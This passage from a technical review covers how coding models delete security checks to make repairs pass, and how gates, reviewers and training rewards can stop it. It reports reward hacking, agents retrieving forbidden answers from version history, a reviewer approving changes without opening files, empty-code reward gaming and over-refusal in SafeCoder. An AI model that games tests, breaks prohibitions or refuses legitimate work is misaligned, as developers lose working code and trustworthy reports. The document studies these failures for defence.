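Many teams use static analysis as a gate, which rejects a change if it adds warnings. If *V(P)* is the number of warnings for program *P*, the gate accepts a new version *P′* under this condition:

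```text
V(P′) ≤ V(P)
```

A deletion that leaves no faulty pattern doesn't change *V*, so it always passes.

Static analysis catches some deletions. If an agent removes a function that cleans file paths before the program opens a file, the remaining code may match a pattern for unsafe file access. A team can also write a rule that every route under `/invoices` must include `requireLogin`, so that the tool can report a missing call, but somebody has to write a rule for each check.

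In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL's extended security rules, which are general-purpose, on 21 pull requests with known vulnerabilities. CodeQL identified none of the vulnerabilities and raised one serious warning about something else.

A language model can make static analysis less tedious by filtering out false alarms. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method was 93 to 94 per cent accurate on warnings from real company code. But a model used this way receives only what the analyser reports, so it can't catch a deleted check that produced no warning.

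### How SCAFFOLD-CEGIS protects existing checks

Chen, Bian and colleagues built the SCAFFOLD-CEGIS framework after their refinement experiments. It lists the checks in a program before a model changes it, then rejects any new version that is missing an important check.

CEGIS stands for counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method in which a generator proposes a program, a verifier finds an input for which the program is wrong, and the generator uses this counterexample in its next attempt. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS has no formal verifier, but when it rejects a version, it gives the model a written report of what failed and where.

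#### Finding the checks

The framework calls each protected piece of code an anchor and finds anchors in four ways:

- It searches for function names such as `validate_*`, `sanitize_*` and `auth*`, and records each function's parameters and return type.
- It searches for code that usually belongs to a defence, such as `raise PermissionError` or a parameterised query.
- It starts from sensitive operations, such as running SQL, opening a file or executing a command, and traces the data back to the user's input. A function on that path becomes a candidate if it contains a condition or throws an error and its parameters are connected to the data that the operation uses.
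- It adds fixed requirements for each type of program. Database code must parameterise every query, for example.

Tracing the data finds checks with unusual names, such as `isSafePath`. It might miss a login check, because that check examines the session and the sensitive operation may use only an invoice number. The framework works on Python and Java source code, so it would also miss a policy that exists only in a database.

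Critical and high-priority anchors stay in force indefinitely, while the others expire after five or ten rounds unless the framework still finds the code. A model can submit a request to move a check, and the framework then tests whether the new version covers everything the old one did.

#### The four gates

A new version has to pass four gates:

1. **Tests.** Every test must pass.
2. **Scanner warnings.** The number of critical and high-severity warnings must not rise, and the overall risk score per 1,000 lines may rise only within a set tolerance.
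3. **Size.** The numbers of added and deleted lines must each stay within a limit.
4. **Anchors.** A missing critical anchor leads to immediate rejection, and a missing high-priority anchor sends the model back for another attempt. Lower-priority losses produce only a warning.

If the model runs out of attempts, the framework restores the previous version.

The anchor gate caught the three cases described earlier, which the scanners had missed. The framework rejected the deletion of `validate_user_input` because the function's name matched `validate_*`. In the other two, a code pattern exposed the emptied error handler, and a fixed requirement blocked the administrator shortcut.

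#### Comparison with other defences

Chen, Bian and colleagues compared the framework with six alternatives, using GPT-5-Nano to refine the code. They used Semgrep to count serious vulnerabilities at the start and end of each ten-round chain, and Claude Opus 4.5 to count hidden security defects, such as missing validation.

| Defence | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities (Semgrep) | Chains with more hidden defects | 95% interval for hidden defects |
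|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 7–21% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 6–18% |
| Model criticises and rewrites its own code | 11.5% | 10.4% | 6–18% |
| Static-analysis gate | 0% | 20.8% | 14–30% |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 16–32% |
| Test and static-analysis gates | 0% | 12.5% | 7–21% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% | 1–7% |

The paper doesn't give the number of chains in this comparison. The intervals are based on 96 for each defence, the number run per model elsewhere in the study, which fits all the percentages. The figures for hidden defects would also fit 48 chains, which would widen their intervals to 6–25 per cent with no defence and 0.4–11 per cent with SCAFFOLD-CEGIS. The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because the chains came from only 24 programs.

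The static-analysis gate eliminated the increases that Semgrep could detect, but there is no sign that it reduced hidden defects. Chen, Bian and colleagues suggest that it made them more common, because passing the scan may lead a model to attempt larger rewrites. Their data give this little support. The rate of hidden defects was 12.5 per cent without any defence and 20.8 per cent with the gate, but with 96 independent chains, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The model also changed almost the same amount of code with the gate (71,348 lines) as without any defence (71,998). When the study combined the static-analysis gate with the test gate, the rate was again 12.5 per cent.

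SCAFFOLD-CEGIS's advantage over no defence is harder to attribute to chance. Under the same assumptions, a gap that large would occur about one time in a hundred.

However, the 2.1 per cent depends on one model's judgement. Comparing the model's counts before and after refinement should cancel some of its consistent errors, but people confirmed only the three published cases. Chen, Bian and colleagues treat the measure as a sign of the trend rather than an exact count.

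The framework also completed only 77.1 per cent of the requested changes, while the unprotected model completed all of them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making fewer changes, since a change that is never made cannot remove a check.

The three published cases followed ordinary requests, not errors. When a check blocks an operation, the test gate could favour deleting the check, and the anchor gate would have to prevent the deletion. The anchor gate could also block a necessary correction to a faulty check. Chen, Bian and colleagues leave it to future work to let a developer overrule a rejection.

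#### The ablation

An ablation removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. One part of SCAFFOLD-CEGIS turns rejected attempts into advice for later ones, such as "avoid deleting functions whose names contain validate". The ablation tested versions without this learning step, without the gates or without the anchors:

| Version | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities (Semgrep) | Requested changes completed | Retries that succeeded |
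|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.5% | 100% | – |
| Anchors as advice, no gates | 2.5% | 100% | – |
| Gates only | 0% | 72.4% | 20.8% |
| Anchors and gates, no learning | 0% | 66.2% | 23.2% |
| Full framework | 0% | 77.1% | 52.7% |

The gates brought the Semgrep figure to zero, and the learning step recovered some of the changes that the gates would otherwise have blocked. The ablation didn't measure hidden defects, so it can't show which part prevents a model from deleting checks. The anchors are the most likely to do so, since no other part looks for specific checks.

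The ablation may also have used less data than the main comparison. Its completion rates are consistent with a total of 210 refinement steps, but not with the 960 steps in 96 chains.

### Asking a model what the change newly allows

A model reviewer doesn't need a rule for each check, but a broad question such as "Is this change secure?" may lead it to comment on something else. A more useful question is which requests the old code refused and the new code allows. If *P_old(q)* and *P_new(q)* are the answers that the two versions give to a request *q*, the reviewer should look for members of this set:

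```text
{ q : P_old(q) = deny  and  P_new(q) = allow }
```

Every removed check adds requests to the set. So does a justified correction, such as allowing the apostrophe in "O'Brien", so the reviewer should list the requests and leave it to a person to decide whether the application should allow them. The instructions could be:

```text
For each condition, call or setting that this change deletes or alters:
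1. Describe a request that the old version refused and the new one allows.
2. Give the file and line that refused it before.
3. Give the file and line that refuses it now, or write "none".
Open the code that calls the changed lines before you answer.
If you find no such request, list the files you opened.
```

A good answer for the repair that replaces both policy conditions with `true` would be that one signed-in customer can now read another's invoices, and the third item would be "none".

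#### Evidence from deliberately removed protections

No study cited here tests this exact question, but Chen, Wang and colleagues tested something similar. Their benchmark, MalPR-Bench, includes 37 pull requests that visibly reverse part of a real security fix. They reviewed these with PRGuard, a system they designed to propose a vulnerability and then look for evidence in the rest of the project.

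PRGuard identified the vulnerability in all 37 cases, whether it used DeepSeek v4-pro or GPT-5.5. It blocks a change only when it classifies the evidence as complete, so it blocked 33 of the 37 with DeepSeek and 26 with GPT-5.5. With each model, it also wrongly blocked 3 of the 37 versions that had the complete fix.

Missing protections were much harder to find when the code had never contained them. The researchers also ran CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial review tool, on 14 such cases from the benchmark. It blocked 9 of the 14 changes but identified the vulnerability in only 3. In one case, a new feature let users of one project resume work belonging to another. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of how the web page displayed a secret, so a developer could have fixed the display, merged the change and left the projects exposed to one another.

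A deleted check may therefore be easier to find than an omission, if the reviewer sees the deleted lines. But the reviewers probably did better on these 37 cases than they would in practice. The cases come from security advisories published in 2025, which the models may have seen in training, and a real repair can hide the deletion in a large rewrite. When Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated their reviews of 44 pull requests, including these 37, the decision on whether to block also changed in up to a quarter of cases.

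#### Evidence from ordinary vulnerable changes

Model reviewers find fewer vulnerabilities when a change doesn't obviously remove a protection. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models at Airbnb on 40 real pull requests that had introduced vulnerabilities into the company's code. GPT-5.5 found 52.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5 per cent. Only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5 also judged every model's answers, including its own.

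Opus 4.7 approved 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files. Most of these changes were about as small as a typical removal of a security check, such as a one-line parameter change or an edit to a configuration file. When the researchers asked the same model to audit whole files, it read more code and found 36.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a slightly larger set. The last line of the suggested instructions is meant to reveal when a reviewer has approved a change without opening any files.

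Sonnet 4.6 sometimes saw a permission check on a neighbouring function and wrongly assumed that the code under review had the same protection. Asking for the exact line that now rejects unauthorized requests should make this mistake easier to spot.

Newer models do better, at least on other kinds of code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into large C, C++ and Rust projects such as Firefox. The models found between 32.5 per cent (MiniMax M3) and 78.1 per cent (Grok 4.6) of the vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Sol found 76.2 per cent, up from 55.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness.

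In 68 per cent of the misses, the model commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. The models found about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three quarters of the memory errors. A missing permission check is a logic error, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often a model would catch one.

Specialised security tools didn't reliably help. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points on the changes it finished reviewing, at about ten times the typical cost. Neither this study nor Airbnb's measured false alarms.

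How well automated review works depends heavily on the product. In an older study, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) found that Copilot's review feature often missed serious flaws such as SQL injection and commented mainly on style and spelling.

A team can use disagreement between reviewers to decide which changes a person should review. In *SecProbe*, Luo and colleagues had a model score each patch twice, in separate sessions, and sent the patch to a security expert if the scores differed by more than 20 points. The experts reviewed 41 patches and judged 29 of them incomplete. But two sessions with the same model can agree on a wrong answer. Similarly, the model reviewers in Bai and colleagues' frameworks approved flaws that the other roles had missed.

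### What human reviewers miss

Human reviewers are the most expensive option, and they also overlook missing checks. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines. The instructions didn't mention security. One version of the change pasted user input into an SQL query. The other accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

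Of the 80 people who reviewed the SQL version, 52 found the flaw, compared with 14 of the 66 who reviewed the quantity version. Braz and colleagues attribute the difference to the familiar appearance of SQL injection, which several participants recognised as a textbook example.

The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was. Another 13 people found the SQL flaw and 7 more found the unchecked quantity, but 60 participants never found the flaw in their version. Some who found the flaw only after the warning said they had been looking for ordinary bugs the first time.

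The code had never included the validation, so the diff had no deleted line to alert reviewers. They might notice a deleted check more often, but the experiment didn't test that. It does show that a general warning about security is not enough for many reviewers. A specific claim, such as "the server now accepts negative quantities", would leave them much less to find on their own.

People still need to review changes because some questions have no answer in the code, such as whether support staff should be able to create invoices for customers.

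### How many alerts are real

Even an accurate reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if few changes lose a check. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 changes and 3.3 per cent of them lose a check. That is the strict rate from the Terraform study and serves here only as an example. Suppose also that the reviewer detects 90 per cent of the losses and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other changes:

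| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change loses a check | 297 | 33 | 330 |
| Change loses no check | 484 | 9,186 | 9,670 |
| Total | 781 | 9,219 | 10,000 |

The reviewer is right about 95 per cent of the changes, but only 297 of its 781 alerts (38 per cent) are correct. After enough false alarms, developers may start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

At the rates measured for PRGuard with DeepSeek, the share of alerts that would be real is lower, about 27 per cent. It blocked 89 per cent of the changes with a reversed fix and 8 per cent of those with a complete one. The estimate is rough because the 8 per cent comes from only 3 false alarms in 37 changes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 21 per cent. The false-alarm rate may also be lower on ordinary changes, since all 37 complete fixes touched security code.

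Running the text search first takes little compute and can improve these odds. Suppose the search selects 1,000 of the 10,000 changes, including 264 of the 330 that lose a check. If the reviewer from the table reads only those 1,000, it raises about 238 real alerts and 37 false ones, so 87 per cent are real. The team then misses 92 lost checks instead of 33, so it should use this shortcut only with the most expensive reviewers.

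The team can also test an alert before a person reviews it. If the model reviewer describes a specific request, a script can send that request to the old and new versions of the program. If the old version refuses it and the new version allows it, the change has loosened a check, and a person needs to decide whether that was intended.

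## Training models to keep checks

Tests and reviews catch the removal of a security check after it happens. Developers can also try to make models less likely to remove checks by changing what they reward in training. A reward based only on functional tests favours deleting the check, so a repair should earn the full reward only if permitted operations succeed and forbidden ones are still refused.

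### Combining the two scores

Let *f* be a repair's score on the functional tests and *s* its score on the refusal tests, each between 0 and 1. A developer could combine them in a weighted sum or a product:

```text
weighted sum:  w·f + (1 − w)·s
product:       f · s
```

The table below compares the average reward for different choices. As in the earlier illustration, deleting the check passes the functional tests 95 per cent of the time, and attempting the correct repair passes them 60 per cent of the time. The table also includes a harder fault, where the correct repair passes only 20 per cent of the time. Deletion always gives *s* = 0, and every other choice leaves the check intact and gives *s* = 1.

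| What the model does | Sum, *w* = 0.5 | Sum, *w* = 0.6 | Sum, *w* = 0.8 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the check | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Tries the correct repair, easier fault | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Tries the correct repair, harder fault | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Changes nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

With *w* = 0.6, the sum favours deletion for the harder fault. With *w* = 0.8, it favours deletion for both. If deletion passes the functional tests with probability *d* and the correct repair with probability *c*, the sum favours deletion when:

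```text
w > 1 / (1 + d − c)
```

The right-hand side is always at least one half, so a sum that gives security at least half the weight can't favour deletion, as long as deletion brings *s* down to 0.

The reward may still favor deleting a check over repairing the fault if the refusal score, *s*, is the share of refusal tests that pass. If the application has ten refusal tests and only one concerns invoices, deleting the invoice policy gives *s* = 0.9. When the two scores are weighted equally, deletion earns 0.93 on average, against 0.80 for the correct repair of the easier fault. Multiplying the scores also favors deletion, with 0.86 against 0.60. The refusal score should therefore be 1 if every refusal test passes and 0 otherwise.

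*Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) recommends the same strictness for evaluation, counting a program as a success only if it passes every functional and security test. However, a strict score hides partial progress on functionality. In training, a developer can capture some of that progress by keeping *f* as the share of functional tests passed and making only *s* all-or-nothing.

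The training algorithm can make a bad weighting worse. Many of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and the algorithm compares them:

```text
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the harder fault and none is correct. Four delete the check and pass the functional tests, and the other four keep it and fail the tests. With *w* = 0.6, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, so the deletions get an advantage of +1 and the other attempts get −1. With *w* = 0.51, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. If the reward is the product of the two scores, all eight attempts earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the task, which is better than learning to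 delete the check.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found on tasks other than security that adjusting reward weights is an unreliable way to set priorities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with one reward for correct answers and another for keeping answers within a length limit. The length limit was easier to meet, and halving the weight of its reward hardly changed how often the model exceeded it. They then gave the length reward only when the answer was also correct. When they did this with their own variant of GRPO, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The equivalent for security checks would be to reward the model for passing functional tests only when its code also passes every refusal test.

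### What the security score measures

A reward formula can't discourage a model from deleting a check if the security score *s* stays high after the deletion. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a weighted sum, with 0.6 for functional tests and 0.4 for a clean result from the security scanner Bandit. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged none of the programs, so they all got the full security score and differed only in their functional scores. A deleted check usually leaves nothing for Bandit to flag, so a reward like this could score the deletion as highly as the correct repair.

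Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared several security scores in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, using GRPO with an equally weighted sum of functional and security scores as the reward. One security score came from a static analyser, REAL, another from SecCodePRM, a model trained to judge code, and a third from their own system, FALCON, which attacks the program and examines what happens.

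In FALCON, a model writes scripts that attack the generated code, without specifying the correct result. The system discards scripts that fake an attack, for example by replacing the function they claim to test. During training, a program loses its security score only if it crashes or if one of 21 fixed detectors finds evidence of a successful attack. Uncertain cases count as secure. Le and colleagues chose this rule because false alarms would repeatedly penalise correct code and push the model being trained towards over-defensive programs that do less.

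After training, they measured how many solutions to unseen tasks were both functional and secure:

| Security score used in training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser and learned judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |

Every model's training reward kept rising, but the 3B model's results on unseen tasks eventually fell when it trained with the static analyser or the learned judge alone. Combining FALCON with either of the other scores raised the results further, to 52–57 per cent for the 3B model and 71–77 per cent for the 7B model.

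The experiment shows that an equally weighted sum can work when the security score is good, but it didn't compare the sum with a product. FALCON might also miss a deleted authorization check. If a program sent an invoice to the wrong customer, the record would show an ordinary successful request, and a general detector has no information about who owns the invoice. A refusal test written for the application includes that information.

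For larger models, Le and colleagues used FALCON's findings only as feedback during repair, not for training. On two benchmarks, CWEval and SecCodeBench-V2, up to five rounds of repair raised the share of solutions that were both functional and secure by 22.5 to 25.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions. The gains were much smaller on SusVibes, where agents edit whole projects. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks that met the security criterion rose from 20.3 to 25.3 per cent, averaged over three coding agents.

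### Training on secure and insecure code

Earlier methods mostly taught models from examples. SafeCoder (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) added security fixes from real projects to the instructions and answers used to train a coding model. ProSec (Xu and colleagues, 2024) used preference training, which shows the model a vulnerable and a fixed version of the same code and raises the probability that it writes the fixed one.

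*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model on example answers that explained which security rules applied to a request. It then used reinforcement learning (GRPO) with automatic scoring on a mixture of security tasks, ordinary coding tasks and basic security questions.

In one study, a model trained with a simple security reward learned to write no code, since an empty answer contains no vulnerabilities. The researchers changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for insecure code. They rewarded refusals because some requests are malicious, but 0.8 is high enough that, on a legitimate security task, a model whose code is secure less than 80 per cent of the time would earn more on average by refusing.

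PurpCode did not become more prone to refuse, probably because the ordinary tasks in the mixture gave no credit for refusing. Liu, Diwan and colleagues compared it with SafeCoder and ProSec, using the same 14-billion-parameter starting model for all three:

| Measure | Original model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that CodeQL considers secure (CodeLMSec) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
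| Code that works and is secure (CWEval, Python) | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Harmless security requests answered (CyberSecEval) | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% |
| Ordinary coding problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

SafeCoder scored 97.9 per cent, but the model answered only about a quarter of harmless security requests and lost much of its ordinary coding ability. PurpCode avoided both problems. It made a large gain on CodeLMSec but gained only 4 percentage points on CWEval, which also requires the code to work. The CWEval percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 tasks, so the gain there may come from a single task. PurpCode also has a 32-billion-parameter version, the largest model trained in any of the studies in this section.

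*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reported losses for ProSec as well as SafeCoder. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ProSec lowered the share of HumanEval+ problems solved from 79.9 to 59.5 per cent. But Liu, Diwan and colleagues measured a slight improvement on a different model, so the effect may depend on the starting model or on how each group reproduced the method.

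SecCoderX, a more recent method from Wu, Du and colleagues, also tries to keep the code working. A trained judge model decides whether the code is vulnerable, and the reward is that result multiplied by a measure of how closely the code resembles what the model wrote before training. Very short answers lose points, which removes the incentive to write empty code. Averaged over two benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's combined score for secure and working code rose from 32.5 to 35.8 per cent.

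Resemblance is a poor safeguard against a deleted check, though, because removing one login requirement from a long file barely changes its length or structure. Catching the deletion therefore depends entirely on the judge. The judge found 81 per cent of the vulnerable samples in four test datasets, but 41 per cent of its warnings were wrong.

### How AuraForge creates training tasks

AuraForge (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed method for scoring both properties by running code. It turns past vulnerability fixes into training tasks for coding agents. Wang, Zhao and colleagues used it to build AuraGym, a set of 679 tasks from 344 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects.

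AuraForge builds each task from a commit that fixed a vulnerability. It takes the project as it was just before the fix and removes the affected feature, including any protection that belonged to it. It then writes a request for the feature without mentioning the vulnerability or the fix. The agent has to rebuild the feature and work out what the code must reject. A separate step confirms that the original code satisfies the request and that the removal didn't change anything unrelated.

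#### Writing tests around the attack

Two agents write the security tests. The first reads the public record of the vulnerability but can't see the project's code. It describes the following:

- what must always hold, such as "loading a model file never runs code from the file"
- the entry points an attacker controls
- the different ways to attempt the attack, and what an observer would see if each succeeded
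- details that may vary between secure solutions, which the tests must ignore

The second agent works inside the vulnerable project and turns each attack into a test. It can apply and undo the official fix to see how the test results change, but it is told not to base the tests on how the fix works.

A vulnerability in markdownify, a program that converts web pages to plain text with simple formatting, shows how a test can reject a safe fix. The program turned a level-3 heading into a line starting with three `#` characters, and it accepted any level, so a heading of level 2,000,000,000 could exhaust the computer's memory. The official fix treats every level above 6 as 6, and the project's test requires a level-10 heading to produce the same output as a level-6 one. Four solutions written by agents treated such headings as ordinary text instead. This is just as safe, but all four failed the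 project's test. They passed AuraForge's tests, which check that the output stays short.

#### Validating the tests

AuraForge runs the finished tests on the vulnerable and fixed versions of the project, in fresh environments that the test-writing agent can't influence. It accepts the tests only if both runs finish without technical errors and at least one test fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the fixed one. Failed installations, broken imports and lost connections therefore don't count as evidence of a vulnerability.

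Wang and colleagues then compared these tests with those that the projects' developers had written, on 2,450 working solutions to 347 tasks:

| | Developers' tests | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions wrongly rejected | 16.7% | 2.8% |

The two sets of tests disagreed on 179 solutions. A model attacked each of these to determine whether it was secure, and the researchers checked some of the results by hand. Where the two sets of tests agreed, the researchers assumed the result was correct, so they couldn't detect a vulnerability that both sets missed.

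The gap was smaller for authentication and authorization, the areas closest to the invoices example. In these areas, the developers' tests wrongly rejected 10 of 75 secure solutions, while AuraForge's tests wrongly rejected 4. AuraForge's tests accepted 3 of 420 vulnerable solutions.

#### Stopping the agent from looking up the answer

An agent that finds the official fix can pass the tests without learning to write secure code. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 runs on SusVibes in which the agents had network access and the project's full version history. The prompt prohibited retrieving the original implementation, but agents retrieved it in 16 per cent of runs, usually from the version history. One model did so in 40 per cent of its runs.

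To keep the agent from finding the answer, AuraForge supplies each project as a single commit with no history. It also deletes other copies of the answer, including compiled files, download caches and installed packages, and blocks commands that fetch code from the internet. It adds the security tests in a fresh environment only after the agent has finished, and discards any edits the agent made to files the tests use.

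This solution would cause a problem for tasks about existing checks, because an agent can also use the version history to learn why somebody added a check. Task designers would need to put the reason elsewhere, perhaps in a comment or a design document.

### What training on AuraGym achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, attempt the tasks and kept 594 attempts that passed both the functional and the security tests. These covered 300 of the 679 tasks. The prompts for some of the attempts had included a hint about the vulnerability, which the researchers removed before training.

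The small model then learned to imitate the successful attempts through supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so it never received a reward for its own work. But the selection works like the product, since an attempt that failed either kind of test was left out of the training. Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning with these tests to future work.

They also trained a second copy on attempts selected with the developers' own security tests, then tested both copies on 186 Python tasks from SusVibes and 82 new JavaScript and TypeScript tasks:

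| Model | Python: works | Python: works and is secure | JavaScript/TypeScript: works | JavaScript/TypeScript: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, original | 12.9% | 2.1% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Trained with developers' tests | 22.0% | 4.8% | 32.9% | 6.1% |
| Trained with AuraForge's tests | 28.0% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison | 84.4% | 21.5% | 92.7% | 18.3% |

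Averaged over the two sets, AuraForge's tests raised functional passes by 19.7 percentage points and secure passes by 6.2, while the developers' tests raised them by 14.9 and 4.4.

The security gain is smaller partly because a solution must work before it can count as secure. In whole tasks, the original model produced 34 working solutions, 4 of them secure. After training with AuraForge's tests, it produced 82, 18 of them secure. If the secure share had stayed the same, about 10 of the 82 would have been secure. So roughly 6 of the 14 additional secure solutions may come from better coding overall, and 8 from a higher share of secure code. This split is very uncertain because the original model produced only 4 secure solutions.

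Even after training, 64 of the 82 working solutions were vulnerable. The other 22 per cent were secure, about the same share as for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model. The request never mentions the security risk, and the training examples may not be enough to teach a small model to look for it.

The advantage over the developers' tests is also less certain than it looks from the percentages. The difference is 18 secure solutions against 14. AuraForge's tests were also available for 679 tasks, compared with 431 for the developers' tests, so some of the benefit may come from more training tasks rather than better tests. A third copy trained on attempts that passed only the functional tests would have shown how much the security tests contributed, but the study doesn't include one.

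The JavaScript and TypeScript test tasks come from projects that were not in the training set, so some of what the model learned carried over to unfamiliar code. But every test task was of the same kind as the training tasks. A model that has learned to rebuild a feature securely may still disable a policy that blocks an insert.

### A task that would train preservation

In AuraGym, the protection is missing when the agent starts, and no error message points to a check. A task that trains a model to preserve checks would instead start with a working check that has just blocked an operation. None of the studies above has tested the design proposed below.

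1. **Start with a protected program.** It needs functional tests and refusal tests that both pass. AuraForge's fixed versions would be a good source, because each one comes with tests that attack it.
2. **Put a fault in the calling code.** In the billing application, this could mean deleting `owner_id: user.id` from the insert, so that the policy refuses a legitimate invoice.
3. **Confirm that the shortcut exists.** If deleting the check doesn't clear the error, the task can't teach the model to resist deleting it.
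4. **Give the agent only the error and an ordinary request**, such as "Saving an invoice fails. Please fix it." A reminder to keep the policy would make the task easier than the situation it is meant to represent.
5. **Score the result with hidden refusal tests** in a fresh environment. The repair earns its functional score if they all pass and nothing if any fails.

The task is valid only if its tests give these results:

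| Version of the program | Functional tests | Hidden refusal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty caller, check in place | Fail | Pass |
| Faulty caller, check deleted | Pass | Fail |
| Correct caller, check in place | Pass | Pass |

Creating the faults automatically seems feasible, since SWE-smith contains about 50,000 training tasks made by breaking working Python projects. But the faults need to vary. If every task involved a deleted line, the model could learn to restore missing lines without learning anything about checks. In other tasks, the calling code should send the wrong user, an expired session or a price in the wrong unit.

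#### Cases in which the check should change

A model trained only on faulty callers could learn never to edit a check. The training set should therefore include three other kinds of task:

| Cause of the failure | Example | Response that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The check is wrong | The name validator rejects O'Brien | Accept apostrophes and still reject angle brackets |
| The refusal is right | A support employee creates an invoice for a customer without permission | Leave the policy in place and report the refusal |
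| An ordinary fault | The insert misspells a column name | Correct the name and leave the policy in place |

The combined score needs adjusting when a policy correctly blocks an operation, because the model has no permitted operation to complete. The functional part of the score could instead require that the application's other features still work and that the model's closing message identifies the policy that blocked the operation. A program can look for the policy's name, but a person or another model would have to judge whether the explanation is accurate.

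The share of training tasks with faulty checks should be larger than the share of cases the model misdiagnoses, at least until the model can tell faulty checks from sound ones. Otherwise, a model could do better by never editing a check than by trying to diagnose each case. If faulty checks make up 5 per cent of the tasks, a model that never edits a check could still succeed on the other 95 per cent, while one that tries to diagnose each case and is right 90 per cent of the time would do worse. If faulty checks make up 20 per cent, the model that never edits a check succeeds on at most 80 per cent, so the one that diagnoses each case does better.

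### How the training could fail

**Gaps in the tests.** A model makes thousands of attempts during training, so if the refusal tests miss a way of removing a check, the model is likely to find it. For instance, if those tests all query the database directly, the model can switch the server to the secret key and still get full marks. Checking the tests before training may not be enough, because a model can discover new exploits as it improves.

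*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repairs the tests and their environment during training. An attempt that exploits a gap keeps its reward, so the model has no incentive to hide the exploit, but a patch closes the gap for later attempts. In 20 experiments with GRPO on software projects, this reduced the cumulative rate of reward hacking from 36.9 to 0.06 per cent. The share of unseen tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7 to 46.7 per cent. The exploits were ways to earn credit without solving the task, so the results don't show how well the method would catch removed security checks.

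Training could make a model too cautious, so that it stops and reports whenever a check refuses a request, even when the calling code has an obvious fault. Under the proposed scoring, the model would score zero on those tasks because the owner still couldn't save an invoice. Developers should also measure how often the model stops on ordinary repairs outside the training set, which would have revealed SafeCoder's problem.

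**Functional tests can reject sound code.** *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gave a model specific security requirements while it wrote code, without any training. On 59 tasks, the share of solutions that passed every security test rose from 44.1 to 78.0 per cent. The share that passed both the security and functional tests did not improve significantly, mostly because the stricter code rejected values that the functional tests expected it to accept but the task never stated. If a developer trained a model on a reward that multiplied the two test scores, code that failed such functional tests because of a sound check would earn no reward, and the model might learn to write weaker checks. The task or project should therefore state every value that the functional tests expect the program to accept.

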